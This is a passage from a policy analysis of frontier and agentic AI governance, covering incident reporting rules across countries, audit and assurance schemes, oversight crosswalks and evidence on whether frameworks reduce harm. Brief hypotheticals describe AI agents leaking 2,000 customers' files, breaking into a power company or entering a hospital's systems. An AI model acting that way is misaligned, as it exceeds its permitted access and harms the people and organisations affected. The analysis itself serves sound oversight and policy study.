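NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority. Countries differ widely on when they require incident reports.

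| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws on fundamental rights | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU: the most powerful models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |
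| China | Cybersecurity incidents rated "relatively major" or worse | Provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| South Korea | Hacking; leaks of sensitive data or of at least 1,000 people's data | Science ministry or its internet security agency for hacking; privacy regulator for leaks | 24 hours for hacking; 72 hours for leaks |
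| Singapore | No general duty for AI incidents; data breaches that affect at least 500 people or could cause significant harm | Data protection regulator | Three days after the organisation concludes that it must report |
| United States: October practices | Control incidents, voluntarily | Federal government | None that binds |
| California | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | State emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

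China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but its rule covers damage to networks and data, whatever the cause. Its generative AI measures separately impose a duty to report illegal content, with no deadline in hours. South Korea's deadlines come from its older network and privacy laws, not from the AI Basic Act.

If a lender's agent wrongly refused credit to disabled applicants for three weeks, the agent's provider might have to report a breach of fundamental rights under the EU's rules within 15 days of learning about it. None of the other rules in the table would clearly apply, because there was no hacking, data leak or physical danger. If the same agent emailed 2,000 customers' files to a stranger, the lender would have to report the leak in South Korea and Singapore, just as it would if an employee had sent the files.

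A short deadline gets help and warnings out sooner, but the report will contain little more than a guess at the cause, so the EU accepts an incomplete first report. The EU deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, which means a provider with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report. The reporting rule therefore depends on the EU's separate duty to monitor.

The United States may soon have a federal deadline for some of these cases. A planned rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments. CISA expected to finish the rule by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate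 Waits*, 2026). The rule isn't specific to AI, and it would require the organisation that suffers the attack to report it. If a developer's agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to file the report, while the October practices would let the developer decide whether to notify anyone.

### Do the American practices neglect victims?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The document's structure gives his argument some support, since seven of the ten practices concern the developer's own preparations, monitoring and recovery, and only one is specifically about affected parties. A company that finds someone else's agent in its systems needs to know what the agent copied or changed, and the developer may hold the only complete record.

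This is largely because developers are the ones who can prevent these incidents, and keeping an agent out of a hospital's systems helps the hospital more than guidance on recovering afterwards. The agencies also ask developers to create a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. Existing guidance on cyberattacks covers much of what else victims need, since they have to secure their systems and restore their data whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

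That reply is weaker on what happens between the two organisations. A reporting channel helps only a victim who knows whose agent it was, and because the practices are voluntary, the developer can decline to hand over its logs. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, has published a self-check for whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including who to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. A company can settle some of this by contract with its suppliers, but not with a developer it has never dealt with. The EU's reporting rule for high-risk systems doesn't solve this either, because it requires the provider to inform an authority, not the people or companies the system harmed.

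## Who checks an organisation's claims, and does the check count abroad?

An organisation that has tested and monitored its agent still has to persuade customers and regulators to believe the results. It can assess itself, let a customer inspect its work, or pay an independent body to examine it. An authorised organisation, usually one per country, may also confirm that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial, which is called accreditation.

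Suppose a Singaporean software company supplies the benefits office's claims agent and wants to sell it to similar offices in Germany and China. The company has its own thorough test report, but a German official who reads it cannot tell whether the company left out tests that went badly. An outside auditor could reassure her, but the audit might not cover what German law requires.

### Self-assessment in Singapore and the European Union

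Singapore gives companies free software for assessing their own AI systems. AI Verify, which IMDA developed in consultation with industry, is a testing framework and toolkit that checks AI systems against ethical principles, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*. A company runs the tests on its own computers and answers questions about its procedures, so nobody outside has to see its data or model. The company also chooses which system to test and whether to publish the report, and AI Verify sets no pass mark. The report therefore gives buyers the seller's own structured account of its system, not an independent assessment.

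IMDA has since brought in outside testers. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which had specialist firms test generative AI applications already in use. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox has continued this work since July 2025 and also accepts agents. The claims agent's supplier could use the sandbox to get an outside opinion on the whole application, including its connection to the claims database. But the tester doesn't certify the agent, and the company may release it even after a bad result. The programme is partly meant to work out how to test applications well. White & Case note that IMDA drew on the pilot to write a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

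The European Union also relies heavily on self-assessment, but backs it with penalties. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including public benefits, hiring and lending, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database. An authority can later examine the file, order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and fine the provider.

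Fewer cases require an outside checker, called a notified body. They include some biometric systems and products such as medical devices, for which older laws already require one. The provider pays the notified body, but a member state must designate it. The body can demand the data used to train and test the system and, if all other checks prove insufficient, access to the trained model. The provider cannot sell the product without the body's certificate. On a claims agent, a CE mark would mean only that the provider has declared it compliant, though many people assume the mark means an independent laboratory has approved the product.

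### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

To certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, an outside auditor examines its records and interviews its staff. The company pays for the audit, and a national accreditation body can vouch for the auditor. Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what these auditors need to know. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. If the auditor finds a serious failing, the company must correct it to get or keep its certificate.

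Because the auditor examines a process, the less accurate of two products can do better in an audit. Suppose one supplier of AI agents for benefit claims accepts an error rate of up to 5%, measures 4% and records the result properly. A rival accepts no more than 0.5%, measures 0.6% and does nothing about it. The auditor would fault the rival for not following its own procedure, even though its agent makes far fewer mistakes. An auditor might question a limit that ignores risks the company has identified, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for benefit claims and could hardly set one for every use of AI.

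The certificate still has some value to a buyer, since a company that measures its errors and acts on them is more likely to catch the next problem. But it goes out of date quickly. A supplier that updates its model every month will release about twelve versions between annual audits.

American accountants have begun to sell assurance that comes closer to checking the product itself. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's safeguards, with AIUC-1, a certification that involves quarterly technical tests of agents. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the growth of such checks.

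### China's plans for testing agents

China's Implementation Opinions encourage third-party testing of agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance. The agencies also want to "promote mutual recognition of certification and testing results" (Geopolitechs' translation) and to help users choose between agents.

The passage on mutual recognition doesn't mention foreign laboratories. The agencies probably mainly want to spare companies from repeating the same test for every Chinese platform or customer. The Singaporean supplier should therefore not expect China to accept its test results, though the Opinions don't rule this out.

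They also leave open who will pay for the tests, who will accredit the testers and what the testers may see. Current practice gives some indication, since certification bodies in China need state approval. A company that files a generative AI service can assess its security itself or hire someone to do it, and the regulator then reviews the result. In sensitive sectors, a bad test result could keep an agent off the market, whereas an office assistant that did badly would mostly risk losing customers.

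### Britain's market for assurance

The British government hopes that companies will buy independent checks voluntarily, and wants to make them worth buying. A government study in 2024 found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, but customers had no easy way to tell which were good. In its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap of September 2025, the government considered certifying the people who carry out the checks, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people, because the standards for judging methods and firms were still immature.

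The roadmap assigns the first steps to a consortium of professional and standards organisations, which is to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills an assessor needs, and a list of the information developers should provide. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

The list of information may turn out to be the most important of these. A qualified assessor who sees only a sales presentation and ten selected test results can say little about a claims agent. But under the British plan, the assessor's access to information still depends on the contract with the client. No general law requires the client to hire an assessor, publish the findings or act on them, so pressure to do so has to come from customers, investors and insurers. A small charity probably can't insist on an independent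 report before it buys an agent, as a large bank can.

### The White House Accord

The US government has instead asked a few powerful developers to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

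- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports.

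The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

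A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The committee could also meet in January without an auditor's report because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline.

The auditor's task is also narrow. If a developer decides to have staff review 1% of its agents' logs, an auditor who checks whether the controls operate "as intended" can confirm that staff do review 1%. The accord doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether 1% is enough. The ISO certificate has a similar weakness, but an accreditation body at least supervises the ISO auditor.

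Desai also points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a large team with full access to its models, or by hiring the consultants who designed its controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee is told and is supposed to ensure that the company deals with it. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

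Some states have already legislated. Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year and regulates access to the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors, will let only registered auditors offer AI audits, and has asked a state agency to convene groups to write standards for them. Virginia has told a commission to recommend how to license auditors. The Transparency Coalition campaigned for rules of this kind and advised legislators on some of the bills. Five of the six companies in the accord have their headquarters in California, so the state may end up defining "auditor", which the White House did not do.

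### Who counts as independent?

In nearly all these models, the organisation pays its own examiner. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and the Transparency Coalition argues that auditors' reputations keep them honest. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The case is also evidence against that argument, because Enron's investors lost their money before Andersen lost its reputation. Financial auditors also risk losing their licences, but most AI auditors aren't yet licensed.

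More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed stricter terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Developers could still pay evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the findings, and an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Evaluators would get the same access as the developer's senior risk staff. They could speak directly to the board and publish their findings after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details. They would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report.

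These terms would settle most of what the accord leaves open. But many of the signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI, and a rule against other business with developers would exclude some of those organisations' larger competitors. The rule could also leave too few qualified firms to evaluate six companies. Even a well-paid, independent evaluator may lack good methods, since AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

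A government could avoid the commercial conflict by doing the checks itself. In the United States the obvious candidate is CAISI, which already tests advanced models. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer that had quarrelled with the administration might not trust the centre's results, and a foreign regulator might not trust them if the administration favoured the developer.

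*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some non-profit evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body that would test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. That body is funded by American brokers and can fine its members and expel them from the business. An AI version would be much weaker if developers were free to leave it.

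| | Who pays | Who approves the checker | What the checker can see | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: AI Verify | The company | Nobody, as it tests itself | Whatever it chooses to test | Nothing, as there is no pass mark |
| Singapore: sandbox | Mainly the participants | No formal accreditation | The application in use | The company decides what to fix |
| EU: self-assessment | The provider | Nobody, though authorities can inspect later | Everything the provider has | No lawful sale; fines if the provider sells anyway |
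| EU: notified body | The provider | A member state | Documents, data and sometimes the model | No certificate and no lawful sale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | A national accreditation body | Policies, records and staff | No certificate until the company corrects the failing |
| China: plans for agents | Not settled | Not settled; certifiers need state approval | Not settled | Possible exclusion or recall in sensitive sectors |
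| UK: assurance market | The client | Voluntary certification of individuals, as planned | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing automatic |
| US: White House Accord | The developer | Nobody | Not defined | A report to the board committee |

### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another, which helps a company that sells in several countries reuse its evidence. Singapore has crosswalks from AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to ISO/IEC 42001. If the Singaporean supplier has already documented who is responsible for its agent, it can look up the matching NIST subcategories and reuse the document.

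A crosswalk saves paperwork, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the evidence. The requirements it matches may also overlap only in part. If a Singaporean requirement partly matches one of NIST's, and that one partly matches a European one, the Singaporean and European requirements may have almost nothing in common. Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST's draft version 2.0 may move or remove some of the subcategories in version 1.0, and someone will then have to redo the crosswalk.

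### Human oversight in four frameworks

Practically every framework asks for human oversight, so a crosswalk would show a match almost everywhere. The details differ a good deal.

| | What it asks for | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: AI RMF 1.0, Map 3.5 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes | A written procedure and a record of its assessment |
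| Singapore: agentic framework | People approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation regularly audits whether this still works | Approval logs and the results of the audits |
| China: Opinions, item 6 | Users know what the agent does by itself and keep the final decision; the agent stays within its authorisation | Permission settings, notices and a way to overrule the agent |
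| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it; the deployer assigns competent staff | Design documents, instructions, tests and training records |

Suppose the claims agent may grant an allowance on its own but must send every refusal to a caseworker. The supplier has a written procedure for this, and logs showing that caseworkers looked at all 400 proposed refusals last month. The supplier has also tested the caseworkers by adding 20 wrong refusals to the queue, and they caught 18.

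Under Map 3.5, the procedure and a record that someone assessed it might be enough. A rival with a similar procedure, whose caseworkers caught only five of the 20, could claim the same match in the crosswalk. That match would not show the difference between catch rates of 90% and 25%, which a claimant would care about most. The rival could also present its NIST paperwork in Singapore as evidence of oversight, and a hurried reader of the crosswalk might not notice that the paperwork doesn't show whether the caseworkers still catch mistakes.

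For China's item 6, the supplier needs evidence about grants, because the Opinions give users the final say over what the agent does autonomously. Its evidence is about refusals, which a person already decides. The supplier would also have to show that the office learns about the grants and can reverse them. Who holds the right to the final say depends on who counts as the "user". If a caseworker operates the agent, the right belongs to her or her office, but if a claimant uses it at home to apply, the right may belong to the claimant.

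The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier and the office that uses the agent. The supplier would have to show that the screen gives caseworkers enough information to disagree with the agent, and that they can stop it. The office has to choose and train the caseworkers. The 18 correct catches are good evidence for the supplier's part, but they came from trained caseworkers in one office. A German office with new staff and twice the workload might catch far fewer. A crosswalk with a single line for human oversight would not show this division.

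A better crosswalk would grade each match as full or partial and state what is missing. It would be longer and less pleasant to use, but the gaps would give the supplier a list of work to do.

### Why evidence stops at the border

Of the checks described here, the ISO certificate is probably the most readily accepted abroad. Accreditation bodies in different countries generally accept each other's work under international arrangements, so a German buyer can give a certificate from an accredited Singaporean auditor the same weight as one from a German auditor. Acceptance across borders is easier because the certificate covers a management process, which can follow the same standard everywhere. Checks that reveal more about what an agent does tend to depend more on local law, language and use.

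Governments can recognise each other's product checks when they agree on the requirements. Finland and Germany, for example, recognise Singapore's cybersecurity labels for many consumer devices. The countries test for similar things, such as whether a router comes with an easily guessed default password. No comparable baseline exists for agents, and even the word "agent" covers different systems in different countries. "Audit" can also mean different things, from a review of documents to three months of attacks on a model.

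Rules on content are harder to reconcile than definitions. China's national standard on the security of generative AI services lists 31 risks to test for, including content that violates "core socialist values". A German tester would have no reason to check for this. A refusal to discuss a political event might pass a Chinese test but count as a fault in a European one. This problem would rarely affect agents that only process invoices, but it would affect a claims agent that chats with the public.

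Security is another obstacle, particularly for the most advanced models. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as a developer's most privileged employees. A foreign auditor with that access might need a licence under US export controls. A report on whether a model helps with biological weapons may also have to leave out the questions and answers, so a foreign regulator would have to decide whether to trust the American auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. Institutes from several countries can avoid this by running the same tests together, as the international network has done, though it found the results difficult to compare.

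The AI Act allows foreign notified bodies only from countries that have an agreement with the EU. The Singaporean supplier of the claims agent needs no European auditor, however, because public benefits are among the uses for which providers assess themselves. It can put its sandbox results in its own technical file, fill the gaps and appoint a representative in the EU. It remains responsible if the evidence is inadequate. China would be more difficult, because regulators there would probably have to permit this use first. The supplier should keep its original test cases, logs and model versions as well as the final report, since a Chinese laboratory that rejected the report might still rerun the tests.

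## Do the frameworks reduce harm?

Nobody knows yet. No published study appears to have compared harm from AI in organisations that follow a national framework with harm in similar organisations that don't. There is more evidence on how much organisations use the frameworks. Surveys suggest that the frameworks influence many organisations, but that most of these have followed only part of the advice.

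### How many organisations use them

The broadest figures come from a survey that Stanford University's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey ran in 2024 and 2025. They asked business leaders in several regions, excluding China, about "responsible AI", a loose term for practices that keep AI safe, fair and accountable. In 2025, 33% said NIST's AI Risk Management Framework influenced those practices and 36% said ISO/IEC 42001 did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most common answer, at 60%, was the EU's data protection law, which isn't specifically about AI.

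A company that has only skimmed NIST's framework could give the same answer as one that keeps records for all 72 subcategories, so the share that actually follows it is probably well below a third. The survey also scored companies from 1 to 4, where 3 means all necessary practices are in place. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3.

Australia has more detailed data. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the government's National AI Centre, surveyed 418 AI decision-makers in organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. They were recruited through an online business panel in April and May 2025, and reported which of 45 practices, matched to Australia's voluntary standard, their organisations had in place.

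| Group, by score | Share of organisations | Say they have implemented AI standards or guidelines | Average number of practices in place, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 17% | 81% | 4–5 |
| Developing | 48% | 96% | 11–12 |
| Implementing | 23% | 97% | 18–19 |
| Leading | 12% | 100% | 32–33 |

Across the four groups, about 94% of organisations say they have implemented standards or guidelines, but the average organisation has only about 14 of the 45 practices (31%) in place. The official average score is higher, at 43 out of 100, because an organisation gets half marks for a practice it plans to adopt.

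Fifth Quadrant later let any organisation assess itself online. Nearly 250 did so, and their average of 44 points was close to the panel's. The averages agree largely because differences at the two ends cancel out. Among the volunteers, 31% were in the lowest group and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the panel. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* treats the match as a sign that 44 is fair for the whole country, but these differences make it weaker evidence than it looks.

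Both surveys also depend on honest and well-informed answers. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* reports that 58% of organisations claimed confidence, but only 23% had fully implemented human oversight. Fifth Quadrant's later article says organisations are not overstating their progress, because the volunteers rated their own ability at 5.9 out of 10. But that rating still looks generous next to 44 out of 100, if the two scales can be compared.

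Singapore's agentic framework, which first appeared in January 2026, seems to have no comparable figures. China's count of 748 filed AI services measures compliance with a legal duty, not how many companies use its voluntary framework.

### Why steady incident figures prove little

The Stanford survey comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at 8%, although it should have fallen if such policies quickly prevented harm. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

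This doesn't show that the policies failed. Companies probably used AI for more tasks in 2025, which gave it more chances to go wrong. A policy may also teach staff to notice incidents. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and records the 40 that staff notice. It then adopts a framework that halves incidents to 50 and doubles the share that staff notice to 80%. It still records 40, so a survey would find no improvement.

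Public databases have similar problems. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, up 55%. Its editors check each case by hand but rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor, which searches news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Without knowing how many AI systems were in use, nobody can tell whether recorded incidents rose because AI became more dangerous, more widely used or more heavily reported.

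Academic research on AI agents has hardly examined whether the frameworks reduce harm. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents, and nearly all were conceptual or legal. The only one labelled as empirical collects practitioners' views. Raji and Bashir could have missed studies of outcomes, because they weren't looking for them and excluded work without peer review.

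### Indirect evidence

The experiments with teams of agents support some individual safeguards, such as appointing a safety lead or blocking checkout until an agent has read its messages. But the researchers made sure those safeguards were in place, and the Australian surveys suggest that many organisations don't do so.

Cyber security has had management standards for much longer than AI, but certified companies might suffer fewer break-ins either because of the standard or because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Studies of AI will also have trouble separating these explanations. In Fifth Quadrant's panel, 46% of the leading organisations had at least 1,000 employees, compared with 24% of the emerging ones. If the leaders had fewer incidents for their size, their larger security teams could be the reason.

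The share of business leaders who report that responsible AI policies improve business outcomes rose by seven percentage points in a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That may encourage companies to adopt such policies, but a company can improve its business outcomes without reducing harm.

### Do organisations skip the expensive parts?

A common criticism of voluntary guidance is that companies ignore it when it costs them money. Fifth Quadrant offers some support for this, observing that "commitment is running ahead of control". Among the volunteers, 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI and 45% had set up a risk or governance committee. Only 21% gave the public a way to seek redress for harm, 20% had robust processes for detecting problems such as declining performance in live systems, and 17% had oversight suited to autonomous or self-learning systems. A redress scheme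 is more expensive than a committee because it needs staff and may lead to claims for compensation.

The figure for autonomous systems may be low partly because many organisations have none. In the 2025 panel, 38% of the developing group and 47% of the implementing group used agents. Respondents to the Stanford survey named gaps in knowledge as a main obstacle more often (59%) than budgets (48%) or uncertainty about regulation (41%).

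Clearer guidance can help with the first and perhaps the third. It can do little about budgets, and a legal duty or a demanding customer has more effect there. Of the volunteers, 34% plan to start monitoring for declining performance. A follow-up survey of the same organisations would show how many obtained the funding.

### Goals without thresholds

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) points out that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act set objectives and requirements but don't provide a unified model for governing an agent as it gains autonomy. The food wholesaler could read all three and still not know how many correct payments its invoice agent should make before getting a higher limit.

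Their own proposal has four stages, from agents that only advise people to agents that work largely alone within set policies. An agent moves up after it has proved reliable, but they don't set an error rate for any stage. Their example of an agent that answers customers' emails illustrates the proposal but doesn't test it.

Like governments, they have difficulty setting an acceptable error rate because it depends on what the system is used for. Their comparison also leaves out Singapore's agentic framework, which covers much of what happens while an agent runs but sets no error rates either. Canada's score can't serve as an error rate because it is based on a questionnaire rather than on how often a system fails.

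A government could avoid the problem by asking each organisation to publish the limit it chose and the result it measured. The wholesaler might report that it accepts one wrong payment in 1,000 and found two in its last 4,000 payments. Customers could then judge both numbers. The reports would also help researchers, who need to know which organisations follow a framework before they can compare them with those that don't.

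### Definitions and the speed of revision

Osmond and Jego argue that official documents lack a common definition of an agent and also confuse agents with powerful models. The G7's principles, for example, single out the most advanced models. But an older model with permission to change a database can act, while an advanced model that only writes text cannot. In Osmond and Jego's view, such rules cover systems that pose no special risk and miss the permissions, sandboxes and connecting software that determine what an agent can do.

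That was a fair description of many general frameworks in March 2026, when they wrote, but it doesn't fit the guidance governments have issued since. The six cyber security agencies' guidance of May and the British interim advice of August deal directly with permissions and isolation, as IMDA's framework does. Such criticism can be out of date by the time it is published. Raji and Bashir's July review, for example, still describes Singapore's framework as the only one dedicated to agents, about two months after the six agencies' guidance and China's Opinions came out.

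But frequent revision may be unwelcome to companies that have just trained their staff on one version, and it gives researchers little time to measure what that version achieves. In Australia, simpler guidance replaced the voluntary standard on 21 October 2025, after only 13 months, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*. The change responded to industry's requests for clearer advice, according to the department's *Supporting safer AI adoption*. Fifth Quadrant had finished its report based on the old standard only eight weeks earlier.

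### What the company case studies leave out

Governments use company case studies to show that their advice is practical. Companies with working agents have more reason to volunteer than those that had to switch theirs off, so the cases are likely to show better results than average. The case studies also leave out some of the most useful figures, such as the error rates of the agents at Dayos and Terminal 3.

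Some cases had problems as well as successes. GovTech acknowledged that approval requests had become a burden on its users. A collection of cases from Singapore's financial sector also covers implementation challenges and lessons learned, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit*.

A single case can show that a safeguard is feasible, which is often what a manager wants to know. To show how well it works, IMDA could ask every company how many tasks its agent carried out, how many it got wrong, how many of those mistakes the safeguards caught and how much the rest cost. It could also include a company that gave up on its agent and explain why.

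### Singapore's financial regulator as a test

Defenders of voluntary frameworks also expect sector regulators to turn general advice into something that companies take more seriously. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has done this for finance. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines for all financial institutions that cover all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

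Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects institutions to oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout the AI life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. These expectations are not statute, but a bank will find them harder to ignore than IMDA's framework because MAS supervises the bank and can ask what it has done.

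The guidelines will take effect slowly. MAS reviewed the use of AI at key banks in 2024 and originally proposed a 12-month transition, as Rahmat Lim noted. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions have one year for some parts of the final version and two for others.

| Date | What MAS expects or plans |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | A consultation on what further guidance for agents would be useful |
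| From 7 October 2027 | Oversight and risk management systems |
| By 7 October 2028 | Life-cycle controls, and the skills and resources to apply them |

A bank that launched an agent now could therefore run it for nearly two years before these guidelines' full life-cycle controls took effect, though other banking rules apply in the meantime. As in Australia, governance comes first and operational safeguards come later. This order makes some sense because someone has to be responsible for the safeguards before the bank can build them, but customers get most of their protection from the safeguards themselves.

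Banks can already get advice on managing AI risk. In March 2026 MAS published an AI risk management toolkit it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). In July it announced work with the industry on safeguards specifically for AI agents (Lim, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026).

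It is doubtful that this counts as adoption of Singapore's national framework. MAS drew on its own review and on discussions with financial institutions. It intended the guidelines to complement its existing principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. IMDA's framework may have influenced the guidelines, but there is no clear sign that it did. The case is better evidence that a sector regulator can add pressure without a new law. It cannot yet be evidence of less harm, because no institution has to meet the first expectations until October 2027.

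### A study that could show an effect

All of Singapore's financial institutions face the same deadlines under the guidelines, so there is no comparison group within Singapore. Researchers could compare its banks with similar banks in a country without such guidelines, before and after each deadline. If wrong payments by AI agents fell by 50% in Singapore and by 30% in the other country, the guidelines might explain the 20-point difference, but not the whole fall.

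Choosing companies at random would give more convincing evidence. Suppose a government wants to help 200 wholesalers apply IMDA's framework to their invoice agents but can train only 100 this year. It picks the 100 at random and trains the others next year. The careful companies should then be spread fairly evenly across both groups.

Independent auditors would then check a random sample of each agent's actions without knowing which group the company belonged to. They would count harmful actions, such as payments to the wrong account, per 10,000 tasks and record the money lost. They would look equally hard in both groups, so the result would not be distorted if trained staff noticed more of the harm. They would also have to record which safeguards each company put in place. Otherwise, a finding of little or no benefit could mean either that the framework doesn't work or that companies didn't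 follow it.

The outcome measure largely determines how many companies the study needs. Suppose researchers only asked whether each company had an incident during the year, and 8% of the untrained companies did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%, they would need about 550 companies in each group. To detect a fall to 6%, they would need about 2,550 in each group, which is six times as many as Fifth Quadrant's whole panel. If they counted individual actions instead, they should need far fewer companies, since one agent may make thousands of payments a month.

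Even a large trial would probably miss rare disasters, so researchers need incident reports from whole industries over several years to study them. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems and India's planned incident database could supply some of these reports. They would be much more useful if they included the framework the organisation followed, the safeguards it had in place and the number of tasks its agents carried out that year. Without the number of tasks, researchers couldn't distinguish 20 incidents in a million tasks from 20 in a thousand.
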